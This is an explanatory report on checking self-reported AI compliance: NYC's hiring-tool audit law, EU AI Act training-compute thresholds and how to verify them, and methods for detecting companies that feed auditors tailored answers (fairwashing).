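For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from the 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where investigators find no report but can't call that a violation, because they don't know whether the employer's tool falls under the law. As a result, investigators can't count how many employers broke the law.

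The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which is unknown. If 20% did, about 78 should have published reports, and the 18 published reports would mean a compliance rate of 23%. An inspector who accused every employer that didn't publish would then be wrong about 84% of the time. If 60% used covered tools, the compliance rate would be about 8%, and the inspector would be wrong about 42% of the time.

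Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools treat groups fairly similarly, or because developers adjust them to meet the four-fifths threshold, which they have strong reasons to do, according to the study. Employers with bad results may also choose not to publish them. Suppose 1,000 employers use covered tools and half of them would have a ratio below 0.8. If 10% of those with good results publish and 1% of those with bad results do, the public will see 50 good audits and 5 bad ones, so 91% of published audits will show good results.

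### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective". Their test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, failed to reach the department 75% of the time. A less authoritative source, the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that there were 12 test calls, and two real complaints in two years.

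The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The department had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The comparison is good evidence that the department checked reports badly. But the companies' names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had already published something, so it can't be used to estimate how many employers never published a report.

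The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. But a lack of complaints is very weak evidence of compliance. In its guidance, the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants can hardly know if the employer sent no notice. An employer that ignores the whole law is therefore less likely to draw a complaint than one that sends a notice but omits the audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* also concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

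The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadlines and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for violators beyond those named in complaints or to study why so few people complain. Those changes would have done the most to find employers who never report.

The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more posts on top of about 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the department and two other city agencies declared that relying on an algorithm does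 not excuse a violation. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but neither it nor the other changes alter the test employers use to decide that they are exempt.

### Telling exemption from avoidance

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. An inspector would need different records to recognise each one. The table, which combines two of the reasons, lists some suggested records.

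| Why nothing appears | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Software contracts and the file on a recent hire |
| It considers its tool exempt | The written weights, and decisions to compare with them |
| It has never heard of the law | Any earlier legal advice, and its response to a warning letter |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | The auditor's contract, and proof that the tool is switched off |
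| It has an audit but withholds it | The auditor's report and invoice |
| It posted the report somewhere obscure or sent notices by mail | The web address or copies of the notices |

A random sample of employers is the only way to estimate how common each reason is. If the department randomly selected 200 employers with no posted audit and found that 30 were using covered tools, it could estimate that 15% of all employers with no posted audit were breaking the law, give or take 5 percentage points. But sampling is an inefficient way to catch individual violators, because most of the work would go into checking employers that were not breaking the law.

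Inspectors can find employers that use hiring tools more efficiently from vendors' customer lists, since everyone on them has bought one. The lists don't cover software that employers build themselves. The city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere, so inspectors may have to piece the lists together from employers' contracts and vendors' advertising. Inspectors can also use a tool's records to check whether an employer's claim of exemption is true. If recruiters nearly always follow the score when it disagrees with the other criteria, the score carries more weight than the employer admits.

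Complaints cost the city least and can alert it to a tool that no list includes, but they come only from people who suspect that software judged them. The department already uses a more active method for sick leave. The National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department wrote to more than 56,000 employers and began to compare their workers' use of sick leave with the usual rate in their industry. If the rate is low, the department looks for other evidence. It has no such benchmark yet for hiring tools, because no reliable figures exist on how many employers use them.

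Sources disagree about whether the department may look for violators proactively. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office considers proactive enforcement lawful but rare. Money seems to be the bigger obstacle, since the department said it lacked resources.

The low fines compound the problem of unlikely detection. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with every day of unlawful use counted separately. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If silence saves an employer $50,000 a year in audit fees and legal risk, the chance of paying that maximum must exceed 9% to deter the employer. If the city can prove only 30 days of use without an audit, the fines total at most $44,000, and silence would be cheaper even if detection were certain.

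The EU's AI Act also lets companies classify themselves, but it requires them to record their decision. The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk by default. Under Article 6, the provider, usually the software's maker, may decide that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers can't use this exemption for systems that profile people. A provider that claims it must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing that registration in November 2025, but lawmakers kept it when they amended the Act in 2026. Once these rules apply, inspectors will be able to draw a sample from the companies that declared themselves exempt, which no one in New York can do. The database will still omit providers that ignore the Act altogether, so inspectors will need other ways to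 find them.

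## Checking a reported figure: training compute and legal thresholds

A company that does report a figure may understate it. Under the EU's AI Act, the most important figure for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, is training compute. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model must meet the Act's strictest duties for such models, and the developer counts the operations itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions that rely on self-reported compute and found that none had an independent technical way to verify it.

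### Why the law presumes risk above 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51 of the Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these before a model exists, so the Act presumes that any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The 2026 amendments kept this presumption, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

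Training compute grows with a model's number of parameters (the values it learns) and the amount of training data, and models have generally become more capable as both have grown. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. They still consider compute a crude proxy for risk and recommend using it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

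A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

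A provider that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP avoids these duties but must normally still document its compute and show the figures to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk. An inspector checking an open model just under the threshold may therefore lack the records they most need.

### What counts toward the total

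Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Experts disagree about what this should include. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data, and 0.8 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, which adjusts the model for particular uses. It also uses 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private training text with an older, larger model, which itself took 20 × 10²⁴ to train. The table compares the Commission's rules with those of Heim and Koessler and those in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

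| Use of compute | Amount (10²⁴ FLOP) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Heim and Koessler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
| Generating the private text | 3.0 | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training the older model | 20.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Total** | | **11.8** | **8.8** | **8.0** |

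Only the Commission's rules put this model above the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count because it usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and because companies may fine-tune the same model many times. But they report that such later improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The share of compute used for them has also grown, and was about 20% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When a different company fine-tunes a model, the Commission treats that company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute.

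Under the Commission's rule, a company must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training material that another model generated. If the company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Public synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, partly because an auditor can't see from a finished dataset how many samples the company discarded. Their rule is easier to check, but they acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted.

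Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, creates the largest gap between the compute that is counted and what the threshold is meant to capture. The new model can gain abilities that took far more compute to create. In the example, the excluded 20 × 10²⁴ is more than everything else combined. But counting it would often be impractical, because a company that trains on the outputs of a competitor's model may not know how much compute that model took.

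Merged models raise a similar problem. If a company builds one model out of ten, each trained separately with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would add up their compute and get 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would do the same if the company blended the models' parameters into one set. If the ten became specialised parts of a larger model, however, their default is to count only the largest of the ten compute figures, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP. They concede that this could allow a company to hide compute, and would reconsider if companies exploited it.

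An inspector should therefore recalculate a low figure under the Commission's rules before treating it as suspicious. The company in the table might report 8.8 × 10²⁴ because it followed a published expert study.

### Two estimates of one training run

Erben and colleagues recommend that every provider estimate its compute in two ways. The parameter-based method multiplies the work per piece of text by the amount of text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore

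C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A more detailed calculation, which also accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The simple formula is quite accurate here, and both results are well above the threshold.

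The hardware-based method starts from the chips. It multiplies their number by the training time, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assume, for illustration, that training took 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. Then

C ≈ 16,384 × (6.05 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

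The close match with the first estimate is partly due to the choice of assumptions. Utilisation in language-model training typically ranges from 20% to 60%, which would give estimates from 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 5.9 × 10²⁵. An inspector who knows only the chips and the dates can be confident that this run crossed 10²⁵, but needs utilisation logs to confirm the reported figure to better than a factor of about three.

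The same arithmetic can quickly test a company's claim that it stayed under the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 such chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 days, and at 20% they take 35. A company that ran such a cluster for two months on one model and reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need to explain the discrepancy.

### How large a gap should prompt questions

Honest estimates often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and other work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That standard is unlikely to implicate honest companies, but it is far too lenient near the threshold. If a company reports 9 × 10²⁴, its hardware estimate would have to exceed 9 × 10²⁵ before the gap counted as evidence. A company that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ and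 reported 9 × 10²⁴ would show a gap of only a factor of 1.7, which is within the range found for honest estimates.

Some large gaps also have innocent causes. During training, chips often save memory by repeating calculations instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission doesn't count the repeated operations, so the declaration would be correct. The two methods agree better if the company counts only unique operations when it measures utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes these "model FLOP" from "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats. The estimate can also be wrong because of the peak speed used. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a clerk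 who copies the 8-bit speed from the data sheet for a 16-bit run roughly doubles the estimate. Together, the repeated operations and the wrong speed could produce a threefold gap without any dishonesty.

A sensible inspector would therefore ask for an explanation whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, however small the gap. If both fall on the same side, a gap of more than two would justify asking for the underlying logs. Neither result would show that the company had lied.

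This matters more because the Commission lets a provider use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the actual compute behind any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold.

Erben and colleagues would settle close cases by averaging the two estimates, but their study recommends the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. For estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, which differ by the usual factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 0.995 × 10²⁵, so the model would exceed the threshold only under the geometric mean. Averaging also rewards a company for lowering either estimate, so an inspector should look at both estimates as well as their mean.

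The more serious weakness is that both estimates rely on the company's own data. A company can invent a training log and a token count to match, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the two estimates would not expose this fraud. They suggest energy consumption as a third source, but that figure may also come from the company.

### Evidence from outside the company

An inspector can also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and how well a model predicts text helps forecast its scores on groups of tests. If a model declared at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP performs like others trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer may have under-reported. The same comparison can reveal a model whose developer never declared its compute. But a model may also perform well because its developer found a better method or better data,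 and compute predicts scores on individual tasks poorly. Used alone, this check would cast the most suspicion on the most efficient honest developers, so it is better for choosing whom to question than for proving that someone under-reported.

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this for billing. Their records set an upper limit on the size of a training run, and the developer can't easily alter them. The records are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same group, or when a developer spreads its work across several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud provider for records to support its own report.

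To find undeclared runs, a regulator first needs to know who could conduct one. Cloud providers could identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters from company announcements, chip sales or satellite images. The revoked US executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a training run on such a cluster would pass the EU's threshold in about three days, so a map of clusters identifies potential developers but shows little about what they trained.

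Compute accounting is meant to close this gap. The operator of a data centre declares what its chips did and lets a verifier rerun parts of the work. If the verified uses add up to nearly all the centre's capacity, too little was left for a secret training run. But the account must be very complete. Over a year at 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 10²⁵ could fit into an unexplained 5%. With 100,000 chips, it could fit into 0.8%, which is far smaller than the ordinary uncertainty about repeated calculations.

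Whistleblowers can reveal what none of these records show, such as a manager's order to leave part of a run out of the total. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. The tool helps only if someone knows about the omission and is willing to report it.

The legal position of these checks varies a lot.

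| Check | Legal basis in the EU |
|---|---|
| Two estimates | The Commission can demand information under Article 91, but its guidelines let providers choose one method |
| Performance against declared compute | The Commission can evaluate models under Article 92 |
| Cloud providers' records | Unclear; voluntary cooperation is possible |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Unclear |
| Mapping of clusters | Regulators can use public sources; the Act does not require owners to register clusters |
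| Whistleblowers | Article 87 applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections |

The Commission has begun to use the first of these powers, though apparently for other purposes. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about safety, security, copyright and training data. A similar request about compute would give a provider some reason to answer, because refusal alone risks a fine, as Stan reports.

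### Looking for a crowd below the threshold

Economists use the bunching test to detect responses to a threshold without examining individual cases. If a tax rises sharply at an income of €50,000, some people will earn or report slightly less than that. A chart of incomes will then show too many people just under €50,000 and too few just over it. To measure the excess, the analyst fits a smooth curve to the number of people at incomes further from the threshold, uses it to predict how many should be just below, and compares the prediction with the actual number.

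Suppose 40 models were trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About two of them should fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. An inspector might find four, but four or more would turn up by chance about 14% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the inspector would have to flag only counts of six or more. If companies' responses to the threshold doubled the expected number from two to four, this test would detect the effect only about 21% of the time.

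With 4,000 models, the same curve would predict 200 in that band, give or take about 14 by chance, so a doubling to 400 would be unmistakable. Tax authorities have this many cases, but the AI Office probably does not. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, so the test could become more useful if the higher forecasts prove right.

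Some problems would remain even with more models. Providers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would first have to collect their figures. An error of up to 30% in each figure would also make a cluster of models just below the threshold harder to detect. Developers may also choose training runs of similar size for ordinary reasons, such as the number of chips they own.

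Even a clear excess of models just below the threshold would not show what companies had done. Some may have under-reported their compute. Others may have trained a smaller and less capable model to avoid the duties, which is consistent with the law's purpose. Others may have kept the capabilities and moved the work into something that doesn't count toward the threshold, which is gaming even if it is legal. An inspector can use the test to decide where to look, but would then need the logs of each model in that group.

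### Does compute resist circumvention?

Erben and colleagues list resistance to circumvention among the main advantages of training compute. They argue that using less compute limits what a model can do, and that companies can't easily avoid this under current training methods. The argument goes back to Heim and Koessler (Lennart Heim is an author of both works), who state that a developer that cuts compute gets a worse model if everything else, including the model design and training method, stays the same.

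But developers don't hold everything else constant, as the study's evidence shows. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of school mathematics. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, for about 2% more compute. If later improvements are worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, as Heim and Koessler report, then a model trained with between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ without them. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that technically comply but evade its intent.

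Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are gradual progress rather than active circumvention. This is a fair defence of the developers but a weaker one of the threshold, which misses a capable model whatever its developer intended.

A narrower version of the claim has better support. According to the study, developers have tended to spend their efficiency gains on even larger training runs, and small models that do well on one kind of test still lack the flexibility of large ones. A company that wants the best model in the world will probably use every efficient method and a great deal of compute, so it will cross 10²⁵ anyway. A company that only wants to match last year's best model can avoid the threshold much more easily. To cover that company, the Commission has to rely on its power to designate models below the threshold, which it can use on its own initiative or after an alert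 from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

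## Checking that the audited system is the one people use

A reported figure can be accurate but describe a different system from the one people use. A bank might let an auditor question its loan model through a special connection, and use that connection to return answers that treat men and women more equally than the bank treats its customers. Researchers call this fairwashing. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists two related tricks, in which a company presents a biased sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness or justifies unfair decisions with fair-looking explanations.

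Many fairness audits measure demographic parity, which holds when a system gives favourable answers to the same share of each group. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable answers divided by another's, and the parity gap is the difference between the two rates. If a bank approves 50% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor estimates the gap from an audit set, the list of cases the auditor asks the system about.

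A company can hide a gap in approval rates between groups by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that two changed answers out of 400 can hide a gap of 1 point if half the cases come from each group. Each group then has 200 people, so one changed answer moves its approval rate by half a point. Hiding a gap takes fewer changes when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are women, four changed answers can hide a gap of 10 points. Demographic parity doesn't measure whether answers are right, so the auditor needs something else to compare them with.

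### What is known about Meta

The best-documented recent case concerns scam advertisements in Japan. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search for ads by keyword. Its staff realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well the company fought scams. According to internal documents described in *‘Not findable’* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Malay Mail, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

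Meta replies that this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect some users. But once Meta had cleaned up the popular searches, their results were no longer good evidence of how many scam ads other keywords would have found. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the requirement Meta had feared, which was to verify the identity of all its advertisers. The documents do not prove that the clean-up caused that decision. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that in 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of EU law over how it assesses and reduces the risk of scams. Meta rejects the findings.

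In another case, Facebook gave researchers incorrect data, but there is no proof that it did so intentionally. Allen (2022) reports that the company accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of all US users, from data it gave to the research group Social Science One. Researchers had used the data for two years. Feinberg reports that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the gap by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published. A spokesperson told Business Insider that a technical issue caused the error.

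In a third case, Meta and independent scientists worked together to study whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm polarises its users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) notes that the study drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before and during it. This is a good reason to doubt that the results describe the usual algorithm, but it does not show that Meta changed the algorithm to influence the results.

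### Checking answers against private labels

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect reference labels, which are independent evidence of the right answers. The auditor then checks whether the company's answers show a parity gap and whether they disagree with the labels more than an accurate model's answers would. The largest acceptable disagreement is the tolerance, τ. The distance from the labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap is δ.

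Suppose a bank's audit set has five men and five women, and three of the men and two of the women are labeled as deserving a loan. The auditor allows two disagreements with the labels, so τ is 2. Changing one woman's label to an approval would make the labels look fair, so δ is 1. The bank's real model approves four men and one woman, a gap of 60 percentage points. It wrongly approves one man and wrongly rejects one woman, so its honest answers disagree with the labels twice, the most the auditor allows.

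To close the gap, the bank must change at least three answers, chosen from the four men it approves and the four women it rejects. There are 56 ways to choose three. In six of them, the bank corrects both of its errors and has one disagreement left. In the other 50, it has three or five disagreements, and the auditor rejects its answers as inaccurate. A bank that chose three at random would therefore fail about 89% of the time. A real bank would probably do better, because it has some idea which applicants were borderline.

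This protection disappears if the bank knows the labels and the tolerance. The proof takes four steps:

1. The bank can work out every set of answers that the auditor would accept as accurate.
2. It can also work out every set of answers that has no parity gap.
3. At least one set of answers must meet both conditions. Otherwise nobody could pass, and the auditor could have failed the bank without asking it anything.
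4. The bank submits one of those sets and appears both fair and honest, whatever its real model does.

In the example, the bank would send back the labels with one more woman approved. A larger audit set or a stricter tolerance doesn't help, as long as passing remains possible. The result also applies to other reference knowledge, such as a public model the auditor uses for comparison. The company has to see the questions to answer them, so the auditor must keep the labels secret. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) studies a similar weakness in published scoring rules, which a platform can satisfy by favouring versions of a harmful message that score lower but do the same harm.

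### The chance of detection

The 2025 study uses geometry to derive a general formula. It treats the answers to *n* questions as a point in *n*-dimensional space and measures distances in straight lines. The answers the auditor would accept as accurate form a ball of radius τ around the labels, and the fair-looking answers form a flat surface at distance δ from the ball's centre. The theorem assumes that the company's true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. A dishonest company moves its answers to the nearest point on the flat surface, and the auditor detects this if that point is outside the ball.

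With three questions, the surface is a plane that cuts the ball in a circle. The company escapes detection if its true answers lie directly above or below that circle, inside a cylinder that runs through the ball at right angles to the plane. Removing the cylinder leaves a ring of height 2δ. By a classic result known as the napkin-ring theorem, the ring has the same volume as a ball of radius δ. The detection rate is therefore

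P = (4/3)πδ³ / (4/3)πτ³ = (δ/τ)³.

If δ is half of τ, the auditor detects 12.5% of dishonest companies. If the ratio is 0.8, the auditor detects 51%.

For any number of questions, the formula should be

P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. The published version has a minus sign where the plus stands inside the brackets. This seems to be a slip, because the proof subtracts both volumes that the two terms represent. The three-question case confirms it. At a ratio of 0.5, W₃ is 0.667, the integral is 0.208 and the last term is 0.375. The plus sign gives 1 − 0.583/0.667 = 12.5%, as it should, while the minus sign gives an impossible 125%.

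With the corrected formula, ten questions give a detection rate of 56% at a ratio of 0.5 and 98% at 0.8. These rates are only a rough guide to real audits, where answers are often yes or no and some models are much more likely than others.

The formula also shows that private labels are useless if they have no parity gap. In that case δ is zero and so is the chance of detection, because a company that moves to the nearest fair-looking answers never moves its answers further from the labels. The method works best when accurate answers would show a large gap, since a company then has to give many wrong answers to look fair.

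But an honest company may give the same answers. If a bank changes its model for all its customers so that it approves men and women at equal rates, its answers may differ from the labels just as much as those of a bank that made the change only for the auditor. The theorem rules out false alarms by assuming that an honest company's answers always fall within the tolerance. In practice, an auditor can use the labels to tell that a set of answers is inaccurate, but not whether customers get the same answers.

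### How much unfairness companies could hide

The experiments in the 2025 study used two datasets. The first was US census records for Minnesota in 2018, from which models predicted whether people had jobs. The researchers measured the gap between people recorded as white alone and everyone else. The second was a collection of celebrity photographs, from which models predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. Here the researchers measured the gap between men and women.

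To simulate dishonest companies, the researchers adapted four standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers the auditor saw. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often all of the original unfairness. Even honest models' answers differed from the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so the auditor had to tolerate a lot of error.

The researchers then varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries in four settings, two with photographs and two with census data. Larger audits eliminated the hidden unfairness in only one setting, the prediction of smiles. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models all have similar accuracy and the auditor can set a tight tolerance. In the other three, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 queries.

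Auditing more people doesn't reduce how much a company can shrink the gap between two groups by changing its answers. Suppose the company's honest answers are wrong 10% of the time and the auditor tolerates 15%. With 1,000 people, half in each group, the company can change 50 correct answers in one group of 500 and reduce the gap by 10 points. With 10,000 people, it can change 500 correct answers in a group of 5,000 for the same 10-point reduction. The larger audit measures the disagreement more precisely, but the auditor still tolerates the same rate of it.

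A stricter tolerance would cause false alarms. The experiments set the tolerance at the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers trained for the task. A regulator who copied this rule would flag any honest company whose model was less accurate than that one.

### Comparing the audit with what users see

An auditor can check more directly by finding out what answers ordinary users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proposes comparing the company's audit answers with a second source that the company cannot tailor to the auditor, most obviously its public website. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data connection and its public interface.

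If the auditor can match every case exactly, a single mismatch shows that the two sources differ. Matching is often less certain. For example, a hiring tool's audit connection might record each applicant's sex, while the public application form takes only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess sex from first names. The rule in the study is correct for 94.2% of French names, so even an honest company will produce some mismatches.

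Suppose the matching is wrong 6% of the time and the auditor compares 100 cases. An honest company will have six mismatches on average, and 11 or more only about 4% of the time, so the auditor could investigate at 11. If a company has altered 10% of its audit answers, the expected number of mismatches is

(0.10 × 94) + (0.90 × 6) = 14.8,

and the auditor will detect it about 89% of the time. If the company has altered only 5%, the chance falls to about 47%.

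The auditor must estimate the 6% error rate from independent data, such as a census. If a company could persuade the auditor that a 15% error rate was normal, 14.8 mismatches would not look suspicious. The auditor should also query both sources at the same time and record the model version, because the company may have updated its system between the audit and the comparison.

The study tested the method on a simulated company whose income predictions gave women an impact ratio of 0.24. To reach 0.80 in the audit, the company had to alter 32% of its negative answers for women. The auditor detected this 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. However, the study's formula implies a detection rate close to 100% for these figures, so the 70% is not a reliable guide to how many comparisons a real audit would need.

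The two-source method tests separately for unfairness and concealment, which matters because they call for different legal responses. It also avoids the main problem with private labels, since a bank that has honestly changed its model for everyone will give the same answers through the audit connection and the public interface. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act focus on dedicated audit connections and do not address auditors' access to public interfaces.

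### What a company can change after the audit

An auditor who finds no mismatch has learned only about the cases it checked, at the time it checked them. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company could add after certification while keeping every audited answer the same. In the worst case, the parity gap can grow by at least

(N − B) / s,

where N is the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of people audited, and s is the size of the larger group.

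For example, a certified model might approve half of 5,000 men and half of 5,000 women. To widen the gap in favour of men, the company could approve the 2,500 men it had rejected and reject the 2,500 women it had approved, so N is 5,000. If the auditor checked 1,000 of these people, the company could add (5,000 − 1,000)/5,000 = 80 points to the gap. With 4,000 checks, it could add 20 points. If the auditor instead chose 1,000 people at random, about half would be people whose answers the company had no reason to change, and the company could add about 90 points.

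Few companies would want to discriminate as much as possible, and ordinary models can't give an arbitrary answer to each person. When Verma and colleagues tried this with logistic regression and neural networks, the added unfairness was lower than the worst-case figures, and it fell as the audit grew. Their result is a good reason not to treat an audit certificate as permanent. It also shows why it helps to hide which cases the auditor checked, since the company in this setup has to know which answers to leave unchanged.

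### Hiding the auditor's questions

The auditor can plant some questions to which it already knows the system's real answers, perhaps because customers have shown it the decisions they received. Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one of *k* planted questions exposes a manipulation as

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,

where *m* of the *n* audit answers are false and *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a planted question. With 50 planted questions and *q* at 80%, an auditor would detect 20 false answers out of 400 about 87% of the time, but two false answers only 18% of the time.

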